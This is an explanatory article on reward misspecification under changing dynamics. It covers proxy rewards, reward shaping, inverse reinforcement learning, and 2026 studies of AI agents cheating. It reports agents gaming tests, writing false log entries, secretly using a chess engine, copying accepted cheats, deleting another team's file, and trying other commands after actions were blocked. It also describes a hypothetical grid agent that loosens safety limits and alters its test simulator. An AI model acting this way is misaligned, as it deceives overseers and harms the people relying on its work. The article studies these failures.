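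The other test used an epidemic simulation based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent tightened, loosened or kept the social distancing rules, relying on test results because it couldn't observe true infection numbers. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also counted political damage. When the researchers increased random testing, the proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly. Anyone who monitored only the proxy would have missed the decline in both tests. Two policies with nearly the same proxy reward can differ widely on the true reward, so a new ability may do harm without noticeably raising the proxy reward.

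In Riverraid, greater ability did no harm. The agent flies a plane over a river, and the true reward is the game's score, which includes points for destroying enemies. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy worked because the game's dynamics normally keep a surviving plane moving forward. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the simulation ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward without any progress along the river.

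A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward offers limited reassurance. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in every case they tested except one, which replaced commuting time with speed at the merge, yet the true reward fell in several of the others. They measured each correlation over 30 runs of a particular policy, so it describes only the situations that policy reaches. For example, the robot's log entries correlated perfectly with deliveries until it could write to the log.

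Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by measuring how much an agent's choices differed from a trusted policy's. Each detector they reported had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A change in dynamics makes detection harder still, because a large difference from the trusted policy could reflect either adaptation, such as a robot leaving an icy bridge for the road, or harm, such as a robot writing a false entry.

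### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

A designer who knew every future action could check each one against the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain if the designer has to set it without knowing what the agent will be able to bring about.

In the model, an outcome can be a whole history of observations. A "consequentialist" reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂, and the agent, which knows the environment exactly, picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

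Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the reward. Their example is a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there harmlessly. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the unrelated reward is optimised.

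Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that these rewards are independent of what the environment makes possible. An agent that perfectly optimises the proxy then avoids catastrophe only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_max) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A fixed-length message from the designer needs at least that many bits. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and p_max is the highest attainability of any outcome. The last term, D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), measures how far apart the probabilities a and b are.

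A simplified case shows why the bound has this form. The outcomes are divided at random into L = 1/p_max groups, only one of which will be attainable. Each group represents a different set of dynamics under which the same reward has to work. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. Since the designer can't predict which group that will be, the top-ranked outcome has to be good in enough of the groups to keep the average above the threshold. This takes about D bits of information per group, and information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is about L × D bits.

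The bound can be small. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With a p_max of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. The bound is prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer or individual outcomes are far harder to attain.

Marklund and colleagues argue that for an agent that maintains software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They describe an agent that runs the code for an electricity grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes would increase its reward while making a blackout more likely.

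The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that rewards are independent. Real preferences follow patterns, and a simple rule such as "avoid blackouts" sorts a vast number of histories at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known categories, where all outcomes in a category have the same true reward. The extended theorem uses the attainability of a category instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

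This argument is weak for broad categories. A capable grid operator can almost always achieve *some* history in which the lights stay on, even though any particular history is very unlikely. If the most attainable category has an attainability of 0.9, the bound in the numerical example drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits. A defender of the theorem could reply that "the lights stay on" includes histories that are terrible in other ways, and that dividing the category finely enough to exclude them would make each part harder to attain. The disagreement therefore depends on how finely human preferences divide the outcomes within a capable agent's reach, which the theorem doesn't determine.

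In the model, the designer also does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Real designers know a good deal about where their agents will work, so they can concentrate on the outcomes their agents could bring about. They can also revise a reward when they see it fail. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any one failure, and suggest that agents should keep learning human preferences after deployment. Their result is most worrying where the first failure is irreversible.

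The argument also assumes a gap between V₀ and V̄, which Marklund and colleagues support with examples but don't prove exists in practice. If the gap were small, D would be close to zero and the theorem would require almost no information. The theorem also assumes that the agent perfectly optimises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues point out that a system whose training has ended doesn't explicitly optimise a reward, although it may behave as if it did.

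Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that a limited agent can benefit from a poor proxy. Their limited agent starts from a base distribution over policies that are as good as possible without any information, then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from that base. In the resulting distribution, each policy's base probability is multiplied by e^(λ × proxy value) and the total is rescaled to 1. If the base policies sometimes differ in true value, then some proxy and some positive λ give a true value above V₀, however few bits the designer can convey.

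The proof shows only that a helpful combination exists. Its proxy is a scaled-down true reward plus random noise, and a systematic error can behave differently. Suppose p is 0.05 and the robot with log access starts with a policy that chooses the bridge, the road or a false entry with equal probability. The policy's true value is 0.57, and any increase in λ lowers it because the false entry has the highest proxy value.

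Now suppose that the base policy makes a false entry only 1% of the time and otherwise splits its choices evenly between the two routes. The true value rises from 0.846 to a peak of about 0.848 near λ = 4, then falls to 0.65 at λ = 30 and 0.23 at λ = 50. Mild optimisation is safe here only because the base policy rarely makes false entries. This is a reason to keep an agent close to behaviour that people have already found acceptable, though the gain in this example is tiny.

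### Measurements of cheating in 2026

AI agents based on language models now have tools that let them cheat in many ways. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

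The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model faces the same scenarios, so the differences come from the models, not from changes in the dynamics. The rates also don't show which policy is optimal, since a model that almost never cheats and one that usually cheats can't both be close to optimal unless cheating and honest work score equally well.

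These rates also depend on what the tester counts as cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a test that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its "ability" at chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required Astra to do its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The engine was available both times, so the difference came from the clearer instruction, not from a change in the dynamics.

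A direct test of a new ability would keep the model and the task the same and add one way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides many of the necessary tools by building detectable exploits into ordinary coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent uses them. Taking an ability away may achieve less than expected. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that tried other commands after developers blocked certain actions on GitHub.

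In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, changing the agents' circumstances while keeping the programming task the same. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

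The record gave the agents information about which methods worked and what the system would accept, but it didn't change the consequences of submitting any piece of code. An agent working alone could have written the same cheat and passed the same tests. The optimal policy for an agent that already knew how the tests worked was therefore the same, and an analyst who looked only at the reward and the dynamics would have predicted no change in behaviour.

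Vaid's other experiments suggest that both kinds of information matter. When the instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The rejections showed that the method was unacceptable, but agents could still learn from the code how to pass the faulty test.

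The effect depended on the model and the context. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

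Neither Vaid nor Gray Swan measures an optimal policy. Earlier training had already shaped the models' behaviour, under rewards that may have differed from the test scores. An optimal policy would mix cheating and honest work in the same situation only if both had exactly the same expected total reward, but many of these models cheat in some runs and not in others.

A cheating rate is also a poor measure of harm. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor of the models' reasoning and actions may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. For example, a robot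 that makes false entries in 1% of its runs may lose one parcel each time if it can edit only its own delivery records, but could lose thousands at once if it can edit a whole depot's log.

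## Writing a reward that stays correct when the dynamics change

The false log entry became a problem when the robot gained a new ability, but a reward can also go wrong without one if it gives credit for a step that was useful only under the old dynamics. An agent that receives no reward until the end of a long task may learn slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead in the right direction. Researchers call this reward shaping.

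### A bonus for setting out on the road

Suppose the designer trains the delivery robot in winter, when the chance of falling off the bridge, p, is 0.15 and the road is the better route. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for setting out on the road. The road is then worth 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, while the bridge is still worth 1 − 2p. The robot now prefers the bridge only when p is below 0.07, rather than below 0.095.

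| Chance of falling (p) | Bridge | Road | Road with bonus | Best route | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | Bridge | Bridge |
| 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | Bridge | Road |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | Road | Road |

The bonus does no harm in winter, and it would be harmless on a dry bridge with p at 0.05. But if a thaw brings p down to 0.08, the robot stays on the road when it should switch to the bridge. A designer who tested the reward only at 0.05 and 0.15 would miss the problem.

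The loss at 0.08 is just 0.03, and it can't exceed the bonus if the robot collects the bonus only once. But if the robot can turn back after its first step on the road, it can set out and return for ever, collecting the bonus each time it sets out. Shuttling like this is worth 0.05 / (1 − γ²), or about 0.26 when γ is 0.9, which is less than either route earns. It beats every route once the bonus exceeds 1 − γ². When γ is 0.98, that threshold is about 0.04, so with a bonus of 0.05 the robot would shuttle for ever instead of delivering the parcel.

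Real agents have behaved like this. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a robot footballer that earns a reward for getting the ball, so it touches the ball repeatedly without trying to score.

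### Turning the bonus into a potential

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the robot moves on. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The designer can reproduce the road bonus by giving the first stretch of the road a potential of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.0556, and every other state a potential of zero.

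| Step | Shaping term | Worth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to first stretch | 0.9 × 0.0556 − 0 = +0.05 | +0.05 |
| First stretch to second stretch | 0.9 × 0 − 0.0556 = −0.0556 | −0.05 |
| Second stretch to delivery | 0 | 0 |

The robot still gets 0.05 as soon as it sets out, but its next step brings a penalty that exactly cancels this after discounting. Turning back brings the same penalty, so shuttling earns nothing. The road is worth 0.81 again, and the best route changes at p = 0.095, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

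### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for every potential, and that no other kind of added term is safe in general. Let R be the original reward and F any extra term that depends on the state, the action and the next state. If F is potential-based, R and R + F have the same optimal policies under every transition kernel. If F is not potential-based, there is some kernel and some R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. (*Robusta* (2021) reproduces the full statement.)

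The first half follows from adding up the shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same discount, so it cancels. After T steps, only the first potential and the term γ^T · Φ(s_T) remain, and the latter shrinks to zero as T grows if the potentials are bounded.

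This sum is the same for every path from s₀, so it doesn't matter how likely the kernel makes each path, and the result holds under any change in dynamics. In each state s, the value of every policy and every action falls by Φ(s), so advantages and action gaps stay the same. Near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, as Klassen points out.

The second half uses a result from *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), which shows that a bounded F is potential-based exactly when all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted sum of F. If that sum is G(s), then F = G(s) − γG(s′), which is the shaping formula with Φ = −G.

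So if F is not potential-based, two paths from some state collect different totals of F. If the dynamics let the agent choose between these paths and the original reward is −F/2, the best policy collects as little F as possible. Adding F changes the reward to +F/2, and the best policy then collects as much F as possible, so no policy is optimal under both rewards. The plain road bonus fails in this way because the agent collects 0.05 on the road and nothing on the bridge.

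The theorem requires safety under every kernel. A designer who knows the kernel exactly can safely use other terms, such as the plain bonus at p = 0.05. Partial knowledge helps less. For example, a designer may know that a robot on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based terms are still the only safe ones in such cases, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them.

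### Conditions for the cancellation

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the agent's return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for adding step-by-step rewards to agents trained on outcomes. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out. If the robot's designer left it out and set a potential of 0.05 on the first stretch, the robot would gain 0.05 and then lose only 0.045 after discounting. The switch would move from p = 0.095 to 0.0925. A designer who changes γ must also recalculate every shaping term.

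If the task ends, the final states need a potential of zero, because the agent never leaves them and so the potential added on entering is never subtracted. A designer who thinks of potential as closeness to the goal may mistakenly give the goal the highest potential. Suppose a completed delivery has a potential of 1 and a fall has a potential of zero. Both routes become more valuable, but the bridge gains more because it is quicker, and the robot keeps using it until p reaches about 0.124.

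Accounts differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it may. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a language model's predicted remaining length as a potential, notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, largely reconciles these accounts. The shaping terms still cancel if the agent loses the same number on leaving a state that it gained on entering, but not if a program reuses stored experience and updates only one of the two numbers. Even when the terms cancel, the proof doesn't show that a learning algorithm will cope with a reward that keeps changing.

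### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem applies to two rewards under the same dynamics. It doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same when the dynamics change, and a good reward shouldn't keep it the same. The robot should still leave the bridge when p passes 0.095.

The theorem also does not establish that the original reward was right. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the values of a false log entry and an honest crossing, so if the original reward favours the false entry, no potential can make the honest crossing the better choice.

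Shaping is usually meant to speed up learning, but it doesn't guarantee that either. The ideal potential is the optimal value function. For the robot at p = 0.05, this is 0.90 at the depot, 0.90 on the first stretch of the road and 1 on the second. Crossing the bridge then earns an average of 0, and setting out on the road earns −0.09 immediately, so the robot can find the best route by looking one step ahead. If p rises to 0.15, these potentials are out of date, but crossing the bridge now earns an average of −0.20, so the robot correctly switches to the road.

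Designers rarely know the optimal values, so they estimate them. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 experiments in which each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the number of steps left. Ng and his co-authors reported that potentials like this could substantially reduce learning time. If the floor became more slippery, the estimate would be wrong and might help less, but the optimal policy under the shaped reward would still be optimal under the original reward on the new floor.

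Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why a bad potential does only temporary damage in simple cases. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose action-value estimates start at the potentials. Experience corrects these starting estimates, though bad ones can still waste a lot of exploration. The equivalence is less reliable with neural networks. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, although in theory this should make no difference.

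### When value is mistaken for reward

Hints can also enter a reward by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies proxy rewards that mix how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else, which the paper calls conflating reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has probability ε of reaching a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and always returns it to the common state. They score each policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

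An agent that always moves spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time in the middle state and the same fraction at the goal. Its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is positive whenever M is above 1. Always moving is the best policy for every ε. The worst policy is to enter the middle state and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

Now let M be 20, and suppose the proxy gives 1 instead of −1 in the middle state but is otherwise correct. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step. Always moving earns (ε × 1 + ε × 20)/(1 + 2ε), or 21ε/(1 + 2ε). The two are equal at ε = 1/19, or about 0.053, so the proxy-optimal policy changes at that value.

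| ε | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, staying | Proxy-optimal policy | Its true average | Best true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.75 | 1 | Move | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1/15 | 1.24 | 1 | Move | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.78 | 1 | Stay | −1 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 | Stay | −1 | 0.19 |

When ε falls below 1/19, the agent's average true reward drops from about 0.9 to −1, the worst possible result, even though the best policy under the true reward stays the same. Marklund and colleagues use a middle reward of M/20 to explain the failure for small ε, but they draw the example's geometry at ε = 1/15. At that ε, with M = 20, the middle reward of 1 is still harmless. It would have to exceed 1.25 to mislead the agent.

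Their formal definition says that a proxy r̂ conflates the reward r with the value V* if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

for some c above zero, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. Here V*(s) measures how much more than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect to collect when it starts from s. The number β is the degree of conflation, while c and k allow for rewards on different scales. At ε = 1/19, the values of the three states, relative to the common state, are 0, 17.2 and 19.1. The proxy in the example then has a β of about 0.11, so a mixture of 89% reward and 11% value is enough to bring the agent to the edge of the worst policy.

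Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy in this example if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, so a β of 0.01 requires a goal reward above 90,000 and an ε below 1/300. The example with M = 20 shows that these conditions are stricter than necessary.

Conflation can be much greater when designers fit a reward to human preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward by assuming that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also care about where a clip is heading. Suppose their choices depend on the rewards in each clip plus the value of its last state. If both clips show a single step from the same state, the start counts equally for both, so the preference depends only on the difference in value between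 the two end states. The program treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward is V* plus a constant, so the conflation is complete.

In the three-state example with M = 20, an agent trained on this fitted reward would stay in the middle state for any ε below about 0.93. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

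The same values would do no harm if they were used as a potential. At ε = 1/19, the agent would earn 17.2 for entering the middle state from the common state and nothing for staying there. The fitted reward goes wrong because it gives 17.2 again for each step the agent stays there.

People may instead judge how good each action is, so that the fitted reward resembles the optimal advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that an exact advantage function, used as a reward, preserves the optimal policies. But this holds only under the dynamics used to compute the advantages. At p = 0.05, the robot's advantages are 0 for the bridge and −0.09 for the road. If the designer keeps those numbers as a fixed reward, the robot will cross the bridge however icy it gets. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the shaping reward depends on the transition, so its average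 for each action changes with the dynamics.

The theorem about small degrees of conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real cases. They suggest the danger is greatest where the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can linger in states that lead to them. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. With a learned reward, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

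### Checking a reward before the dynamics change

It is safest to start by rewarding ends wherever someone can measure them. To check whether something is an end, the designer can ask whether they would still want it if it led to nothing further. Nobody wants the robot to be on the road for its own sake, so the road bonus fails this test. Avoiding a fall passes, because a fall damages the robot whether or not the parcel arrives. A log entry is only evidence of a delivery, so it would be better to reward the customer's confirmation if the robot can't forge it.

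Rewarding only outcomes can make learning much slower. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem with known dynamics in which an agent that sees only its total reward needs exponentially many attempts as the number of features in the reward grows. With feedback after each step, the number of attempts grows roughly with the square of the number of features. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of problems, so the gap isn't universal.

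More detailed feedback on the same reward can help without adding hints. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each attempt into m segments. If the agent receives only a binary signal for each segment, the bounds on its losses during learning contain the factor e^(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps and r is the largest possible reward per step. With 20 steps and r equal to 1, using ten segments instead of one reduces this factor from about 22,000 to 2.7. If the agent instead receives the sum of the rewards in each segment, extra segments hardly help.

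*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) starts from the finding that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer better if its reward differs from the designer's own goal. For example, a planner that can't look ahead as far as the goal may need a reward for a nearby step. But such a reward suits a particular agent in a particular environment, so the designer has to check it again when either changes.

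Outcome rewards can also be exploited, because they don't distinguish between ways of producing the same result. Code can pass its tests, for example, by solving the problem or by being tailored to the tests. If the designer objects to a method in itself, the penalty for it belongs in the original reward and not in a potential, because a potential never changes which method is best.

Bonuses meant only to speed up learning should be potential-based. For an existing bonus of unknown origin, Jenner and colleagues provide a test that doesn't require finding the potential function Φ. The test checks whether all two-step paths with the same start and end collect the same discounted bonus. A mismatch proves that the bonus isn't potential-based. Passing the test proves that the bonus is potential-based only if any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common next state.

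The last check is to solve the problem again under several plausible kernels and score each resulting policy on the true reward. If the true reward is hard to quantify, a person can look at where the agent spends its time, since long stays in an intermediate state are a warning sign. The kernels should include parameter values between those already tested, as well as changes that make the goal harder to reach or let the agent repeat a step. Testing the robot at p = 0.08 would reveal the flaw in the road bonus, and halving ε from 0.10 to 0.05 would reveal the flaw in the three-state example's proxy.

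## Reusing a learned reward under new dynamics

A designer who can't write down what they want may still know someone who does the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from that person's behaviour. Its main potential advantage over copying the behaviour is that the reward may still be right when the dynamics change. For example, a courier crosses the bridge when the chance of falling, p, is 0.05. A robot that copies the courier will keep crossing when ice raises p to 0.15. If the robot instead learns that a delivery is worth +1 and a fall −1, it can work out that the road is now better.

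*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas, who raised the same problem in 1976. He argued that a model fitted to people's past decisions can't predict the effect of a new regulation, because the best decisions change with the rules. To predict how people will adapt, an analyst needs to know what they are trying to achieve.

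### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, but they can make different behaviour optimal once the dynamics change. Suppose the courier occasionally takes the worse route, but chooses the better one more often the bigger its advantage. Over many trips at p = 0.05, how often the courier takes each route shows that the bridge is worth 0.09 more than the road. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the learning program is given the road's value, 0.81. It still has to find the reward x for a safe crossing and the reward y for a fall from only one equation, 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.90.

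| Learned reward | Safe crossing (x) | Fall (y) | Bridge at p = 0.05 | Bridge at p = 0.15 | Best route at p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Road |
| Ignores falls | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Bridge |
| Pays for falls | 0 | 18 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Bridge |

All three rewards fit the courier's behaviour perfectly, and more trips at p = 0.05 could not distinguish between them. On the ice, the robot falls more often, which makes the bridge more attractive under the third reward.

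*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same under the old kernel, so no action's value changes. Under a new kernel, the original and redistributed rewards can have different expectations, so action values may change.

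They prove that the damage has no limit in general. For any true reward, any old and new kernels, and any table of numbers L(s, a), some redistribution under the old kernel gives a reward whose expected value under the new kernel is L(s, a) wherever the two kernels differ. In the robot's case, solving two equations gives the rewards x = 0.9 − 0.5(L − 0.9) and y = x + 10(L − 0.9), which make the bridge worth 0.90 at p = 0.05 and L at p = 0.15, for any L.

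The proof allows rewards of any size, but real learning programs usually limit them. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the rewards that fit the courier's behaviour give the bridge a value between 0.70 and about 0.91 at p = 0.15. This limit rules out the absurd cases, but the range includes the road's value of 0.81, so the program could still choose the wrong route.

Storing the reward by state and action removes redistribution altogether, since the table has no separate entries for next states. It leaves another ambiguity. Cao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), where λ measures how noisy the choices are and the values allow for noisy choices later on. They prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

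r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

where v can be any function of the states. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers and the policy supplies only n(k − 1), which leaves n of them free. The last two terms are potential-based shaping averaged over the old kernel P, so they are no longer safe once the kernel changes. Setting v to zero, for example, gives a reward that simply pays the agent for doing what the demonstrator usually did. Like a fixed table of advantages, it would send the robot across the ice.

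### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward each kind of data would fail to detect, even in unlimited quantities.

| Data | Changes that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Exact action values | Redistribution |
| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
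| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Changes to transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to transitions that the agent can't reach |

The list covers a single environment. If the designer only wants an optimal policy for that environment, most of these gaps are harmless, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour.

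Comparisons of short clips of behaviour have a clear theoretical advantage for transfer. Someone who compares a clip of a safe crossing with a clip of a fall judges the outcomes directly, so shifting reward from one outcome to the other would change the comparison. The learned reward should then remain valid under any change in probabilities, unless the new dynamics allow transitions that were previously impossible. This result depends on a precise model of how people make mistakes and assumes that they don't mistake value for reward.

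### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

An influential early attempt to learn a transferable reward restricted its form instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained two programs against each other. One is a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the agent's. The other is the agent, which learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. For a transition from s to s′ by action a, the classifier's estimate that it came from the demonstrator is

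D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and π is the agent's current policy. When the agent has become indistinguishable from the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere and f equals log π(a | s), which is the advantage for a noisy demonstrator with λ = 1. An unrestricted f would therefore be tied to the training dynamics. Splitting it up gives the shaping part somewhere else to go: h absorbs the values of the states, and g, which depends only on the state, is kept as the reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g should equal the true reward plus a constant.

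In their main transfer tests, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and then trained a new agent on it in another. In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze after the opening in the wall moved from one side to the other. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards after the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. They report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

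| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial method, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the old environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward performed nearly as well as the true reward in the maze. With it, the ant also learned a new gait that pulled it along on its two working legs, but scored well under half of what it did with the true reward. When the same method used a reward that depended on both states and actions, it did no better in the maze than copying the policy.

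A reward restricted to states can't represent a preference between actions, such as a penalty for effort. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation with no change in dynamics, this restriction cut the score on a simulated running task from 1,840 to 892.

### Problems with the guarantee

Fu and colleagues claimed that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the training environment meets a "decomposability" condition. This condition requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state environment where the condition isn't enough. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and it never leaves an outer state. All three states are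 linked, but the reward isn't determined up to a constant.

As a replacement, Zhang and colleagues propose that **P** − I should have rank n − 1, where **P** is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy. This condition isn't sufficient either. In a two-state environment where the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, both conditions hold, but the demonstrator's behaviour is equally consistent with a reward for being in state 1 and a penalty for being there. In a new environment where actions do affect the next state, those two rewards would lead to opposite policies.

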